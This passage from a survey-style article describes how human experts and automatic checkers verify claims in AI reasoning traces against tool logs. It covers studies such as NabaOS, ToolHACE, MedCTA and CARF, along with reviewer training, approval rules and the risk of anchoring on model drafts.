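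Other interfaces direct the reviewer to suspicious passages. Chen and colleagues' interface, ReasonDiag, lays out the steps of a trace along a line and marks likely errors in red. The reviewer can click on a suspected factual error to see web evidence for and against the statement. On average, the automatic checks caught about 80% of the errors in a trace, but only about 31% of the sentences they flagged were wrong. A reviewer would have to dismiss roughly two false alarms for each real error. Chen and colleagues accepted this because a missed error could force the reviewer to search the whole trace. But a reviewer who relies on the red marks may read the unmarked sentences less carefully, and those contain the remaining 20% or so of the errors.

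Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag and rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for helping them find faulty steps. Some found the lines between steps hard to follow when there were many. The participants did not do the same task with plain text, so these ratings measure satisfaction, not accuracy.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues compared two displays by asking 26 researchers and engineers at NASA to edit text that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. Each participant did one task with PaperTrail and another with a simpler interface, which linked sentences in the model's answers to passages in the papers. PaperTrail split the answers into claims and matched them with claims from the papers. It also flagged claims in the answers that seemed to lack support and listed relevant claims that the answers had left out.

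| Measure | Simpler interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the edited text to the model's draft (1 = unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The differences in trust and usability were statistically significant, while the difference in editing was not. Participants trusted the model less but kept about as much of its text. Time pressure may explain part of this, since they had about 20 minutes per task, PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to answer a new question, and more than half complained about the lack of time. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not measure how accurate the edited texts were, so it is unclear whether participants caught more errors with PaperTrail or only felt less sure of what they left in.

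## How a claim is checked against its evidence

Once a claim has a locator, a reviewer can put it through six checks. The easiest come first, because a reviewer doesn't need to ask whether a claim overstates a measurement if no tool made that measurement. The examples below are invented variations on the liver scan.

| Check | A failure | Who can do the check |
|---|---|---|
| The tool call happened | The draft describes a measurement, but the log has no such call | Program |
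| The cited output exists | The locator points to an overlay that the tool never returned | Program |
| The value matches | The tool returned 23 mm and the draft has 3.2 cm | Program, given the units and a tolerance |
| It belongs to the right object, patient and time | The 23 mm is the width of a kidney cyst | Program if every output has identifiers, otherwise an expert |
| The wording is no stronger than the evidence | A probability of 0.58 becomes "confirms" | Expert, with some help from a model |
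| An inference is marked as one | "The lesion is pressing on a vessel" appears as if a tool had reported it | Expert, with some help from a model |

### The call, the output and the value

A program can settle the first two checks by looking in the log, provided that the model cannot write to the log. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes NabaOS, a system in which the program that runs the tools issues a receipt for every call. The receipt holds the tool's name, the time, the number of results, a few key facts such as senders or prices, and digital fingerprints of the input and output. The program signs each receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model cannot forge one, and a claim that cites a non-existent receipt must refer to an invented call.

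Basu tested the system on 1,800 scripted answers, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts (such as five emails when the tool had found three) and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. Comparing two numbers should never fail, so most of the misses presumably arose earlier, when the system had to identify the claim in the prose.

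The inputs the model passed to the tool are also worth checking, because a call with another patient's scan number still produces a real output, but for the wrong patient. The program by Sanayei and colleagues can check these inputs.

To compare values, the reviewer converts both to the same unit and applies a tolerance. For a measurement, one sensible rule is to round the tool's value to the precision of the claim. A claim of "2.3 cm" then matches any output from 22.5 mm to just under 23.5 mm. The tolerance matters most near a cut-off. *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* reports that some disagreements between a checking program and cardiologists resulted from a measurement of 121 ms against a limit of 120 ms. The recordings had one sample every 2 ms, so the 1 ms difference was smaller than the gap between samples.

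### The right object, and no more than the evidence shows

A number in a tool output can match the number in a claim but describe something else. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge, and its grading program tracks which charge, customer or file each observation describes. An agent that has looked up charge C1 and found $49.99 has not established the amount of charge C2, even if C2 is also $49.99. The agent must also have the evidence before it acts. This timing rule makes sense for traces too, since a claim whose evidence arrives later was a guess when the model wrote it.

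Lin and colleagues' program doesn't need a language model because every charge has an identifier. Structures in a scan usually have no identifiers, so a person has to do this check by looking at the overlay.

A claim can go beyond its evidence by overstating a point in it or by adding a new one. Turning a probability of 0.58 into "confirms" is an overstatement, while claiming that the lesion has also spread to the lymph nodes adds a finding. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) makes this distinction in its instructions for a model that compares clinical claims with quotes from guidelines. The model may read the original question to learn which patient the claim concerns, but may not use it as evidence, so a doctor's remark in the question cannot support a measurement in the trace.

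Unsupported wording often appears next to a correct number. *ATRIA* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts reports on heart recordings and has a review agent compare each draft with the measurements. One draft gave the QTc interval, which measures how long the heart's main chambers take to activate and recover, as 444 ms. The draft called this value borderline and listed cut-offs of 450 ms for men and 460 ms for women. The review agent found the 444 ms in the measurements but no source for the cut-offs, and marked the sentence as partly supported. It did not point out that 444 ms is below both cut-offs. Like the grader in Lu and colleagues' project, the review agent runs on the same model that wrote the draft, in this case GPT-5 mini.

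Inferences are acceptable in a trace if a reader can recognise them. NabaOS therefore has the model label each claim by its source, such as direct tool output, inference, an outside source or no evidence. If an agent has searched a user's email, "Alice sent three emails" is direct output, while "Alice seems worried about the deadline" is an inference. The second claim would not fit well under either label if the only choices were "verified" and "unverified". However, NabaOS checks only that an inference's premises exist, in this case that there are emails from Alice, so the reader still has to judge whether she sounds worried.

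### The verdicts

After these checks, the reviewer gives the claim one of four verdicts:

- Supported: the whole claim follows from the cited evidence.
- Contradicted: the claim and the evidence cannot both be right.
- Not in the evidence: the reviewer has looked at the relevant outputs, and they don't establish the claim. They may contain nothing on the point or only something weaker.
- Cannot be verified: the reviewer lacks something needed for a judgement, such as a readable image, the patient's age or the standard that applies. "Within normal limits" is often a claim of this kind, because normal limits depend on age.

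Projects define these verdicts differently. In *VeriFact* (2025), clinicians compared claims from AI-written text with patients' health records. They labeled a claim "not addressed" if the record did not mention it, and "not supported" if the record contradicted it or supported only part of it. Using fewer labels simplifies the work, but readers cannot tell from "not supported" whether the model misread a value or slightly exaggerated it. *Verifiable by Construction* keeps partial support as a separate verdict and adds two rules for mixed cases. If the quote contradicts any part of a claim, the whole claim counts as contradicted. If a checker cannot decide between two verdicts, they choose the one that gives the claim less credit.

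The four claims about the liver scan come out as follows:

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The liver lesion measures 2.3 cm | Supported | The lesion tool returned 23 mm for the liver lesion on this scan |
| It lies in segment VII | Not in the evidence | The overlay shows only the right lobe, which contains segments V to VIII |
| It has grown since the last scan | Not in the evidence | The log shows no call that loaded an earlier scan |
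| The patient needs a biopsy | Cannot be verified | This is a recommendation, and the draft cites no guideline to judge it by |

The location may well be right. A radiologist who opens the full scan might see from the blood vessels that the lesion is in segment VII, and could then cite the slices that show it. The growth claim may also be true, and only an earlier measurement of, say, 25 mm would contradict it.

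To judge the biopsy recommendation, the reviewer needs to find a guideline that covers this kind of patient and lesion, then check whether the supported claims meet its conditions. The growth claim can't be used to meet them. In a similar case, Hong and colleagues' review agent flagged a recommendation to repeat a blood test for heart damage. The recommendation was described as "supported by" European and American guidelines, but the record contained neither guideline text nor a result from that test.

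The verdict can depend on which guideline the reviewer uses. When the same system was asked for evidence that a heart rate of 48 beats per minute was too slow, it retrieved three definitions. The limit was 60 in one and about 50 in the other two. A rate of 48 is too slow under all three, but a rate of 55 would be too slow under only one.

### Testing findings by running code

Calculations can perform some checks that seem to require an expert's judgment. In the ECG study, Claude Opus 4.5 split a piece of reasoning into findings, such as irregular gaps between heartbeats, and wrote code to test each one against the recording. A separate tool marked where each wave began and ended.

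The researchers tried this on cardiologists' notes, using 1,000 recordings and keeping a tenth of them for tuning. The code confirmed 83.0% of the findings, and it confirmed every finding in 66.9% of the notes. The researchers then reversed the descriptions in the notes, for example changing a raised segment to a lowered one. The code still confirmed every finding in 12.4% of these false notes.

Physicians reviewed the failed checks on the tuning recordings and found the wave-marking tool at fault in 63% of them, sometimes by as little as the 1 ms mentioned above. In 17%, they unanimously judged the code right and the cardiologist's note wrong. A failed check therefore shows only that someone should look at the claim again. The result also depends heavily on the checker's tools and model. Without the wave-marking tool, the share of confirmed findings fell to 75.4%, and with a weaker model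 writing the code, it fell to 50.6%.

The models' reasoning did much worse than the cardiologists' notes. The code confirmed every finding in only 15–16% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's traces, and in at most 25–30% of traces from two models trained on heart recordings.

The study tests the step from findings to diagnosis separately. A program removes the diagnosis from the reasoning, searches a database of diagnostic criteria for the closest matches and counts how many belong to the correct diagnosis. When three physicians wrote their own criteria, the closest match was correct about 80% of the time. The test can show that the reasoning resembles the usual argument for the correct diagnosis, but not that the diagnosis follows from the findings.

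### Checking both the patient and the citation

When the evidence is prose, the automatic checker is usually another language model, which can score well even if it skips one of the required checks. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues, 2026) studied checkers that receive a statement such as "cardiomegaly is absent" (the heart is not enlarged), the patient's radiology report and a cited sentence from a medical reference site. A statement should pass only if it agrees with the report and the cited sentence supports it.

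A simple word-matching program without access to the report scored 0.966 on the usual measure, the probability that a supported example ranks above an unsupported one, beating all five general language models in the study. To expose this shortcut, the researchers built pairs of examples with the same statement and citation but different patients, so that the statement was right for only one of them. The word-matching program scored 50% on these pairs, no better than chance. Checkers trained on such examples ranked the right patient higher in 89.7–92.7% of pairs.

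The researchers then tested the checkers on AI-written statements, after setting each one to accept 90% of supported test examples. The trained checkers accepted an average of 23.9% of statements that the patient's report contradicted, and the general models accepted between 22.6% and 38.3%. The two groups differed much more on statements that agreed with the report but had a citation that didn't support them. The trained checkers accepted 16.9% of these, while the general models accepted 83.0%, even though their instructions required support from the citation. The general models seem to have accepted these statements based on agreement with the report alone.

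The trained checkers also rejected many statements that should have passed. When the supporting sentence came from an article they hadn't seen in training, they accepted only 17.7–73.4% of correct statements, compared with 79.1–95.2% for the general models. Some of those rejections may have been justified, because language models had selected the supporting sentences, and when two radiologists read the 12 sentences from unseen articles, both confirmed only two.

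These checkers test only whether one of seven findings is present or absent. They do not cover location, severity or change over time, so a CT version built the same way could not test whether the liver lesion is in segment VII or has grown.

### Errors in reporting a correct tool output

*ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what a model writes after a tool returns its output. The dataset contains 48,741 examples, each with one of five labels. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for two detectors. Kimi 2.6 is a general model that received only instructions, and Qwen3.5-2B is a small model that the researchers trained on their dataset.

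| Label | Meaning | Kimi 2.6 | Trained Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The answer matches the output and covers the question | 77.46 | 97.68 |
| Answer mismatch | The output contradicts a value or fact in the answer | 55.81 | 92.75 |
| Overgeneration | The answer adds content that the output doesn't support | 70.77 | 96.41 |
| Missing tool | The answer refers to an action that no available tool can perform | 59.58 | 94.76 |
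| Undergeneration | The answer leaves out something that the question required | 58.13 | 93.26 |

A mismatch corresponds to the verdict "contradicted", and overgeneration corresponds to "not in the evidence". Undergeneration has no corresponding verdict, because an omission leaves no claim to judge. Yet omissions were the most common fault, at 32.7%, among 2,155 faulty answers that small models produced on their own.

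The researchers created many of the other errors artificially, often by keeping a correct answer and changing the tool output, so they knew exactly where each error was. In one example, the answer converts a printing colour to red 184, green 147 and blue 115. They changed the tool's values to 95, 72 and 54, so the answer no longer matched. In another version, they deleted the tool's red and blue values, so those two numbers in the answer had no source.

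Artificial errors can make detection too easy. At first, 99.0% of the missing-tool examples ended with a question beginning "Would you like", so a detector could have recognised them by that phrase. Answers with additions were also systematically longer than correct ones. The researchers corrected both patterns, but others may remain, and the trained detector probably scored high partly because it had seen errors made in the same way. Ten people checked 500 examples and agreed with the labels in 90% of missing-tool cases, 93% of overgeneration cases and 96–97% of the rest.

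A reviewer also wants to know which words are wrong, and the detectors were worse at identifying them. The trained model averaged 78.95 for marking the exact faulty passage, and 71.79 for contradicted values. Kimi 2.6 averaged 67.84. Detectors trained on other collections of errors reached 47.26 at best, so building a reliable detector for a project will probably require examples from the project's own tools.

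### From a review back to the paper

The claims in a finished text often rest on notes that the model made along the way, and those notes can be wrong even if the text follows from them. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) measured separately whether the notes were correct and whether the text followed from them. Their system reviews AI research papers by reading each one section by section and logging the paper's claims, the system's own questions and other notes. Every strength or weakness in the final review must cite entries in this log.

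Two experienced reviewers audited the results for 30 papers, taking two strengths and two weaknesses from each review. They checked whether the cited log entries gave direct evidence for each point, and whether each entry was accurate to the paper.

| Test | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Review point supported by its log entries | 118 of 120 | 98.3% |
| Log entry faithful to the paper | 150 of 172 | 87.2% |
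| Claims only | 112 of 126 | 88.9% |
| Questions only | 27 of 34 | 79.4% |
| Notes only | 11 of 12 | 91.7% |
| Review point supported, with all its entries faithful | 101 of 120 | 84.2% |

Nineteen points failed at least one test, but only two lacked support in the log. At least 17 therefore followed from log entries that misreported the paper. Someone who checked the reviews only against the log would have approved nearly all 19 points.

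The step from log to review is probably easier than writing the log, because the system only has to restate its own short sentences, whereas the log requires it to turn tables and results into sentences. One of the two main kinds of failure was taking a number from the wrong row or column, and 60% of these misreadings were in tables with merged or multi-level column headings. In such a table, a number's meaning depends on several labels, some far from the cell. The system also works from text alone, so it cannot use the layout that helps a human reader keep the columns apart.

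For one paper, the log listed an error of 0.5251 for a method that used 70% of the data in each of two steps. The correct figure was 0.5336, and 0.5251 was the figure for the 90% version. Both were well below the rival method's 0.7023, so the review's conclusion still held. As with the kidney cyst, searching for the number alone would not reveal the mistake, so a checker also has to compare the row and column labels.

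The other main failure was attributing an explanation to a paper that didn't contain it. One paper reported that shrinking a model by 90% reduced its computation by only 38%. The system logged this result correctly but also wrote, as if it came from the paper, that the model's attention layers accounted for the remaining computation. That explanation may be right, but the system inferred it and should have marked it as an inference.

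The system often revised its log as it read. Fang and colleagues checked 30 revised entries, including all 17 that reversed an earlier verdict, and found that 26 of the 30 were faithful. One of the other four cited a table that did not exist, an error a program could have caught.

Most papers in the audit were labelled by only one reviewer. Both reviewers labelled six of the papers and agreed on 95% of the labels, but because most labels were positive, they would have agreed on about 85% by chance. The audit also does not show what the reviews missed. In a separate test on papers with planted logical errors, the system reported only 27% of the errors. When the planted error was a changed result, about half of the misses occurred because the system had not compared the number with the relevant table or figure.

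### Where automatic checkers and experts disagree

Automatic checkers tend to be stricter than people about wording and sources, as Sanayei and colleagues' program was about the billing date. *EVIDENT* compared an automatic judge with human labels on 126 runs by web-browsing agents and found 91.27% agreement. In one disagreement, a person accepted a page of search results as evidence, while two of the three judge models required the city's own alerts page.

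Missing visual details can also make a judge too strict. EVIDENT's judge first turns the screenshots into a written list of evidence. Its agreement with people was 89–97% with the list, depending on the length of the run, compared with 58–72% when it worked from the images directly. But the judge can't recover details the list leaves out. In one case, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the list did not mention the relevant detail, so the judge had no basis for accepting the claim. Still, when the judge flagged 27 of one agent's plausible answers for missing evidence, three people independently confirmed 25 of the flags.

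Language models are more lenient than experts about whether a passage supports a claim. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues had two models select reference sentences that supported the presence or absence of a finding, and used up to four of these for each case. Two radiologists both confirmed only 18.9% of the sentences used. They confirmed 75.3% of the sentences that a third model had written as support, which were probably more direct.

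In a review of training data, wrongly passing a claim is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, because an expert can overturn a wrong rejection but may never look at a claim that the program has passed. Experts can also disagree with each other. The radiologists agreed on 97.7% of questions about whether a patient's report showed a finding, but on only 71.9% of questions about what a reference sentence supported. In 89 of their 92 disagreements about sentences, one radiologist saw support where the other saw none.

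## How experts screen and revise drafts

After judging each claim, the reviewer chooses one of three options for the trace as a whole. Projects differ on when each option applies.

| Decision | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Every claim is supported or recognisable as an inference, the tool calls run, and no necessary step is missing | The trace gives the lesion's size and the lobe it lies in, with a locator for each |
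| Revise | The reviewer can repair the fault with evidence in the record or with another tool call | The draft names the wrong segment, and other slices show the right one |
| Discard | The image is unreadable, the question has no stable answer, or nobody can obtain the evidence | The question asks whether a lesion has grown, and no earlier scan exists |

In the liver scan draft from the previous sections, the size can stay. A radiologist who wants to keep "segment VII" has to cite the slices that show it, or else write "right lobe". If the hospital has an earlier scan, the reviewer can run the measuring tool on it and record the result. A figure entered from memory would be another claim without a source. If there is no earlier scan, the reviewer has to remove the claim about growth and reconsider the biopsy recommendation, which was partly based on it.

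### A technical and a medical review

The *MedCTA* benchmark shows how two groups of reviewers can divide this work. It contains 107 medical tasks, each with a reference trace of two to four tool calls. One tool reads text in an image, two describe the whole image or a region of it, and the others search the web and do calculations.

A model drafted each trace from the image, the question and the known answer. The prompt required at least two tool calls and a last line that matched the known answer character for character. The model also had to supply "realistic" tool outputs. It therefore invented the outputs in these drafts, and a clinician who checked the claims against them would have learned nothing about the image.

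Technical annotators reviewed the drafts first. They checked that each call used an existing tool, had its inputs in the right format, and took its values from the image or an earlier output. They also cut steps that added nothing. For a CT scan with a possible clot in a vein, for example, a draft might call a tool to draw a box around the vein before asking whether anything blocks it. The diagnosis didn't need the box, and a misplaced box would lead the next tool to describe the wrong tissue. After these cuts, the annotators ran the calls and logged the actual outputs. Under their guidelines, they could not add new tools or change the question or its intended answer.

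Clinicians then checked whether the trace made medical sense, including whether each output matched a plausible finding, whether an essential diagnostic step was missing, whether earlier evidence supported every conclusion, and whether the wording was too confident for an unclear image. They could rewrite an interpretation, add or delete a step, or flag the trace as unresolved.

The annotators look for steps to cut, while the clinicians look for missing steps. An engineer may consider a second look at the same region redundant when a radiologist would call it ordinary caution. It makes sense for the clinicians to review the trace last, provided someone then confirms that it still runs. That check was the final step in this project.

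Only traces that passed both reviews entered the benchmark. The clinicians also checked that the image was readable and the question realistic, and the team corrected or removed any sample that failed either check. Several clinicians judged a subset of samples independently and discussed their disagreements only after the team had calculated how often they agreed. The appendix that describes this procedure gives no agreement rate.

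### Two traces on the way to approval

In one published example, the question asked for the magnification of a microscope figure of gut tissue, and the known answer was 100×. All four tool outputs in the draft reported that the figure showed no magnification, but the draft still ended with "100×", as the prompt required.

The finished task asks instead which cells the figure shows. Its panels are labeled Naive, Th1 and Th2, which are types of immune cell. The source dataset's answer also specified tissue from the proximal colon. That detail may well be true, but the clinicians removed it because nothing in the image shows which part of the gut the tissue came from, so the trace could not support it.

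The other example, which went less well, concerns a bar chart about detecting cancer in sentinel nodes, the lymph nodes that a tumour usually reaches first. The text-reading tool returned five labels: H&E (a tissue stain) and four tumour markers. An early version of the trace inferred the laboratory methods directly from these labels. The reviewers objected that the labels do not name the methods, and added a web search using a query supplied by a clinician. The result linked the stain to conventional histology, and the markers to RT-PCR or related tests for genetic material.

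The clinicians approved this trace, although its final answer also lists the Southern blot, a laboratory technique that no tool output mentions and that comes from the source dataset's answer. The model's draft answer gave only histology and molecular techniques such as RT-PCR, so the approved answer has less support than the draft in this respect. The clinicians' guidelines required the steps to support the final answer fully, though a generous reader could count the Southern blot among the "related" tests.

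### Rewriting by hand

*AgroCoT* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler procedure for 4,759 questions about farming images, such as which pest is on a leaf or how many seedlings are in a plot. Agricultural experts designed a reasoning template for each kind of task, and GPT-4o filled it in from the image and the question, without tools and apparently without being given the answer.

Twenty annotators treated GPT-4o's output as a first draft. They compared each draft with the image, question and answer, corrected factual errors, and deleted assumptions that the image did not support. They also added visual details GPT-4o had missed, repaired gaps in the logic and standardised the format. They edited, expanded or restructured more than 70% of the drafts.

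This figure is the share of drafts that changed, not the share of the text. A draft with only formatting changes may count the same as one an annotator completely rewrote, so the figure doesn't show how many drafts contained a false claim.

According to the paper's main text, the team sent drafts with wrong answers to annotators for repair, but according to the appendix, it discarded them. Discarding them takes little work but removes the questions that were hardest for GPT-4o. Repairing them keeps those questions, though the annotator may have to write most of the trace.

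### Turning comments into edits

An expert can also leave the rewriting to a program and only comment on what is wrong. Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *CO-FACTCHECKER*, built a system of this kind for checking public claims. A model retrieves evidence, then writes a trace, a label such as "mostly false" and a short explanation. The expert accepts the result or writes comments. A small language model, the editor, turns each comment into one of three kinds of edit:

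- Remove deletes a reasoning step, such as one that relies on an unreliable website.
- Modify replaces a step with a corrected version. The original might treat a ban on assault weapons as a ban on all guns.
- Guide adds a general instruction after the last step, such as to judge the claim in its exact wording.

The main model then continues from the end of the edited trace and writes a new label and explanation. A step that relied on a deleted one stays in the trace unless the editor changes it too, so the expert should read the whole trace again.

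The more familiar way to give comments is in a chat, where the model responds to each round with a new trace but the faulty step remains in the conversation it reads. Sahnan and colleagues give a short proof that this puts chat at a disadvantage. Let L be the lowest expected error the model can reach once the faulty step is gone. They assume that if the step is still there and still influences the model, the expected error is at least L + β, where β > 0. A chat can only add text, so it cannot get below L + β however good the comments are, while editing can delete the step and reach L. This conclusion depends mostly on the assumption, and the proof doesn't show how large β is or whether the editor will find the right step to delete.

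The researchers compared the two methods in an experiment where the expert was played by another language model, which could see the published fact-check and gave up to three rounds of comments. The table covers two collections. The first has 987 claims, and the second has 172 claims that are neither fully true nor fully false. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | No comments | Chat | Edits |
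|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label (F1), 987 claims | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Correct label (F1), 172 ambiguous claims | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Match between trace and published fact-check, 987 claims | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Match between trace and published fact-check, 172 ambiguous claims | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

Comments clearly helped with the labels. The advantage of edits over chat is less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals for both differences in F1 include zero. With a larger model, the difference shrank from four points to two. Edits did better on the traces, partly because each round of chat produced a new trace and only the last one was scored. When the researchers joined the traces from all rounds and summarised them, the chat scores rose to 0.32 and 0.29.

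When told in a chat to edit its own trace, the model produced traces that matched the published fact-checks slightly less well than those from an ordinary chat.

Two professional fact-checkers and three researchers in the field also tried both methods. Overall, they preferred the edits, which they found took less effort and followed their comments better. They also liked having one continuous trace, because with chat they had to piece the reasoning together from several replies. However, one participant found chat easier to use. Another saw the editor misinterpret a comment and make the wrong changes, and the reasoning was then hard to correct. Sahnan and colleagues suggest letting users inspect proposed edits. This seems essential for training data, because a misinterpreted comment could otherwise add an error to a trace that an expert appears to have corrected.

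### Correcting only the disagreements

In *CARF*, Agarwal, Visokay and colleagues (2026) had experts correct the model's reasoning only where its decision differed from theirs, which reduced the amount of reading. The task was to screen research papers for a review of methods for establishing causes of death, using the title and abstract to decide whether each paper should go forward to a full reading. A paper that predicts which patients will die, for instance, mentions death throughout but doesn't establish what anyone died of, so the criteria exclude it.

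Three experts divided the papers among themselves and rechecked decisions that a model's initial screening had called into question. The model then screened the training papers again without seeing the experts' decisions, and wrote out its reasoning. Its decisions differed from the experts' in 1,346 of 3,833 usable cases. For each of these, one expert read the abstract, the criteria and the model's reasoning, then wrote a comment on what the reasoning had got wrong or left out.

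The training example keeps the model's original trace, including the faulty reasoning, alongside the expert's comment and the verified decision. A model trained on it therefore learns to write the mistake along with the correction. This may help the model notice its own errors, but the example would make a poor reference solution.

The 2,487 matching cases went into the training set with the model's reasoning unchanged, and the procedure did not require anyone to read that reasoning. If false steps were as common here as in the correct physics solutions described earlier, nearly 390 of these traces would contain one. The tasks are too different for this to be a real estimate, but each paper has only a few possible decisions, so it is presumably easier to reach the right one through faulty reasoning than it is in physics.

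Agarwal and colleagues had first tried giving the model the verified decision and asking it to explain that decision. Training on those explanations made screening worse. They suspect that the model was reasoning backwards from the decision, the problem that Peng and colleagues tried to measure.

### Choosing and training reviewers

A project has to decide what expertise its reviewers need. *MedCTA* splits the work between annotators and clinicians because someone who can spot a malformed tool call often can't recognise a blocked vein. The split also saves clinicians from reviewing traces that don't run.

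Wen and colleagues used 5 undergraduate and 15 graduate students with backgrounds in agricultural science, computer science or related fields. All received the same training on farming scenes, writing reasoning steps and the quality criteria, and had to pass a qualification test. This preparation is probably enough to check whether a leaf has brown spots. Telling two similar diseases apart may be too hard for some of the students, who may have had little training in agriculture before the project.

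Short qualification tests also let some weak candidates through. To pass Lightman and colleagues' 30-question test, a labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 23 questions. Someone who would agree on only 65% of questions in the long run has about a 12% chance of passing, while someone who would agree on 85% has about a 7% chance of failing. If many weak candidates apply, a fair number will pass, so a project also needs to check reviewers' work after they start.

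Tests and written guidelines matter most when only one reviewer handles each case, as in the corrections for the screening task. Agarwal and colleagues point out that experts may emphasise different aspects of the same decision. With one comment per case, the training data will contain those personal preferences, and nobody can distinguish them from the field's shared standards.

### Anchoring on the draft

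The main objection to all these procedures is that a fluent draft influences the person who is supposed to correct it. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting value or text. Experts have to decide which findings matter when they write a trace from scratch, but when they edit a draft they are more likely to fix what looks wrong on the page and may never think of a finding that the draft leaves out.

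There are some signs of this in the projects above. Wen and colleagues argue that their extensive editing reduces any bias towards GPT-4o's style. They also measured how similar other models' reasoning was to the edited traces, on a scale up to 100. GPT-4.1, a close relative of GPT-4o, scored highest, at 88.59, while GPT-5 scored 75.11. Yet GPT-5 gave more correct answers, 63.52% against 58.96%, and human raters scored the two models' reasoning almost equally. This may be because the edited traces still read like GPT-4o. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, from a different company, scored 87.81 for similarity, so GPT-5 may instead write in an unusual way.

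The Southern blot in the approved medical trace suggests that a reference answer can also bias reviewers. The clinicians in that project did not see the predictions of the models that the benchmark would test, but they did see the draft and the known answer, either of which could have made an unsupported phrase look acceptable.

In the screening project, review changed the original screening decision in 114 of the 1,346 disagreements, or about one in twelve. The model may have exposed a human mistake each time, but anchoring could also explain some of the changes, if experts who had been right were persuaded by a well-written argument. To distinguish these explanations, another expert would have to judge the 114 papers without seeing the model's reasoning or the earlier decision.

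There is little evidence that drafts save time, which their defenders cite as a benefit along with exposing specific errors. Even with drafts to start from, constructing and checking the tool calls for *MedCTA* took 164 hours, or about an hour and a half for each trace of roughly three calls, not counting the clinicians' work. Sahnan and colleagues asked their five participants whether working with a model would speed up fact-checking, and the average answer was 3.3 out of 5, where 3 meant "It has potential" and 4 meant "Mostly yes".

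The point about specific errors is more convincing, because a trace that an expert writes from scratch shows one good way to reach the answer but not where the model goes wrong. The screening experts' comments do show this, since each one responds to reasoning the model produced. Looking for disagreements with a model is also an easy way to find human mistakes. When Agarwal and colleagues tried it on 14 known labelling errors, the model's decisions flagged 11.

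None of these four projects had reviewers write traces from scratch for comparison, so their results cannot show how much anchoring lowers the quality of the traces. A direct test would randomly assign some reviewers to receive the draft and others to receive only the question and the tool outputs. People who did not know which group produced each trace would then count the errors and omissions.

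In the meantime, reviewers can write down their own answer and the evidence they expect to see before they open the draft. The screening experts recorded a decision before they read the model's reasoning. Liu and colleagues' experts went further and solved each task independently before anyone assembled the evidence graph. This takes longer, but it gives reviewers something to compare the draft with, so they may notice a missing finding.

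## How several reviewers approve a trace

An expert who corrects a draft can overlook an error or add a new one, so most projects have at least one other person approve the result. Projects differ in how many people must agree, whether reviewers see each other's verdicts, and who settles disputes. Stricter approval rules let fewer unsupported claims through but also reject more sound traces.

### When both experts must approve

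Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SciGen-Verifier*, kept a sample only if two experts in the subject approved it. Their benchmark tests whether models can grade scientific drawings. Each sample has a task, such as drawing a parallel circuit, an image that may or may not be right, a verdict on the image and an explanation. If the image is wrong, the sample also has an instruction for repairing it. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the verdicts, explanations and repair instructions, and ten graduate students, two for each of five subjects, reviewed them.

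The students threw out blurred images, tasks that were too easy and samples with faults they could not repair. If the text had only a small fault, such as a vague instruction, the first student rewrote it and the second decided whether the new wording was right. This left 1,350 samples.

Many of the faulty samples are altered copies of correct ones. A reviewer who saw both could spot a bypassed resistor by comparing the pictures, without knowing anything about circuits. The researchers put the two versions in separate groups to avoid this bias.

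### When a third reviewer settles disputes

In *Sci-MMR*, the benchmark of questions about scientific figures, one expert from the field and one senior reviewer checked each task. The field expert marked the parts of the figure that served as evidence and wrote the evidence statements. The senior reviewer then looked at the original figure and chose to accept or revise, without seeing the field expert's decision. If they disagreed, a second senior reviewer who was new to the task decided. Two boxes marking regions of a figure matched if they referred to the same thing and their overlap covered at least 70% of their combined area.

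The reviewers rejected 25 of 260 tasks and kept 235. Of those, 145 needed no change, 69 needed minor revision and 21 needed major revision or redrawing. The third reviewer had to step in on 24 of the 235.

Faults were concentrated in a minority of tasks. The reviewers changed 1,099 items, such as regions, evidence statements and links between claims, in 90 of the 235 tasks, or about 12 per revised task. If those changes had been spread at random across all 235 tasks, almost every task would have had at least one. A reviewer who finds one fault in a trace therefore has good reason to read the rest more slowly.

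Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedAD-R1*, also had two reviewers work blind and a third settle their disagreements, but only on a small sample. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the correct answers to 130,146 multiple-choice questions about medical images and wrote a trace explaining each one. Five master's students with medical backgrounds divided the review among themselves, an average of about 26,000 approved traces each. The traces are short, averaging 68 tokens in the training set, or a few sentences.

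| How the final trace came about | Traces | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model's first version passed as it stood | 81,172 | 62.4% |
| Accepted after limited manual revision | 10,997 | 8.45% |
| The model wrote it again, once or more | 37,977 | 29.2% |

Every question ended up with an approved trace, which is a weakness. If an image doesn't show what its label says, every trace leading to the "correct" answer is faulty. A reviewer who has a 60% chance of catching the fault in each attempt would approve one of the first three with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, and one of the first five with probability 92%. Limiting the number of attempts would help, provided the project discards any question that reaches the limit without an approved trace.

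To test how consistently people applied the criteria, two annotators judged 1,000 of the final traces, fewer than 1% of the total, without seeing each other's verdicts. They answered yes or no on each of the five criteria that the students had used. They disagreed in 322 of the 5,000 pairs of verdicts, and a senior expert in medical imaging settled those cases. The table shows the two annotators' agreement before the senior expert intervened.

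| Criterion | What the trace must do | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | Rest on evidence visible in the image | 91.20% |
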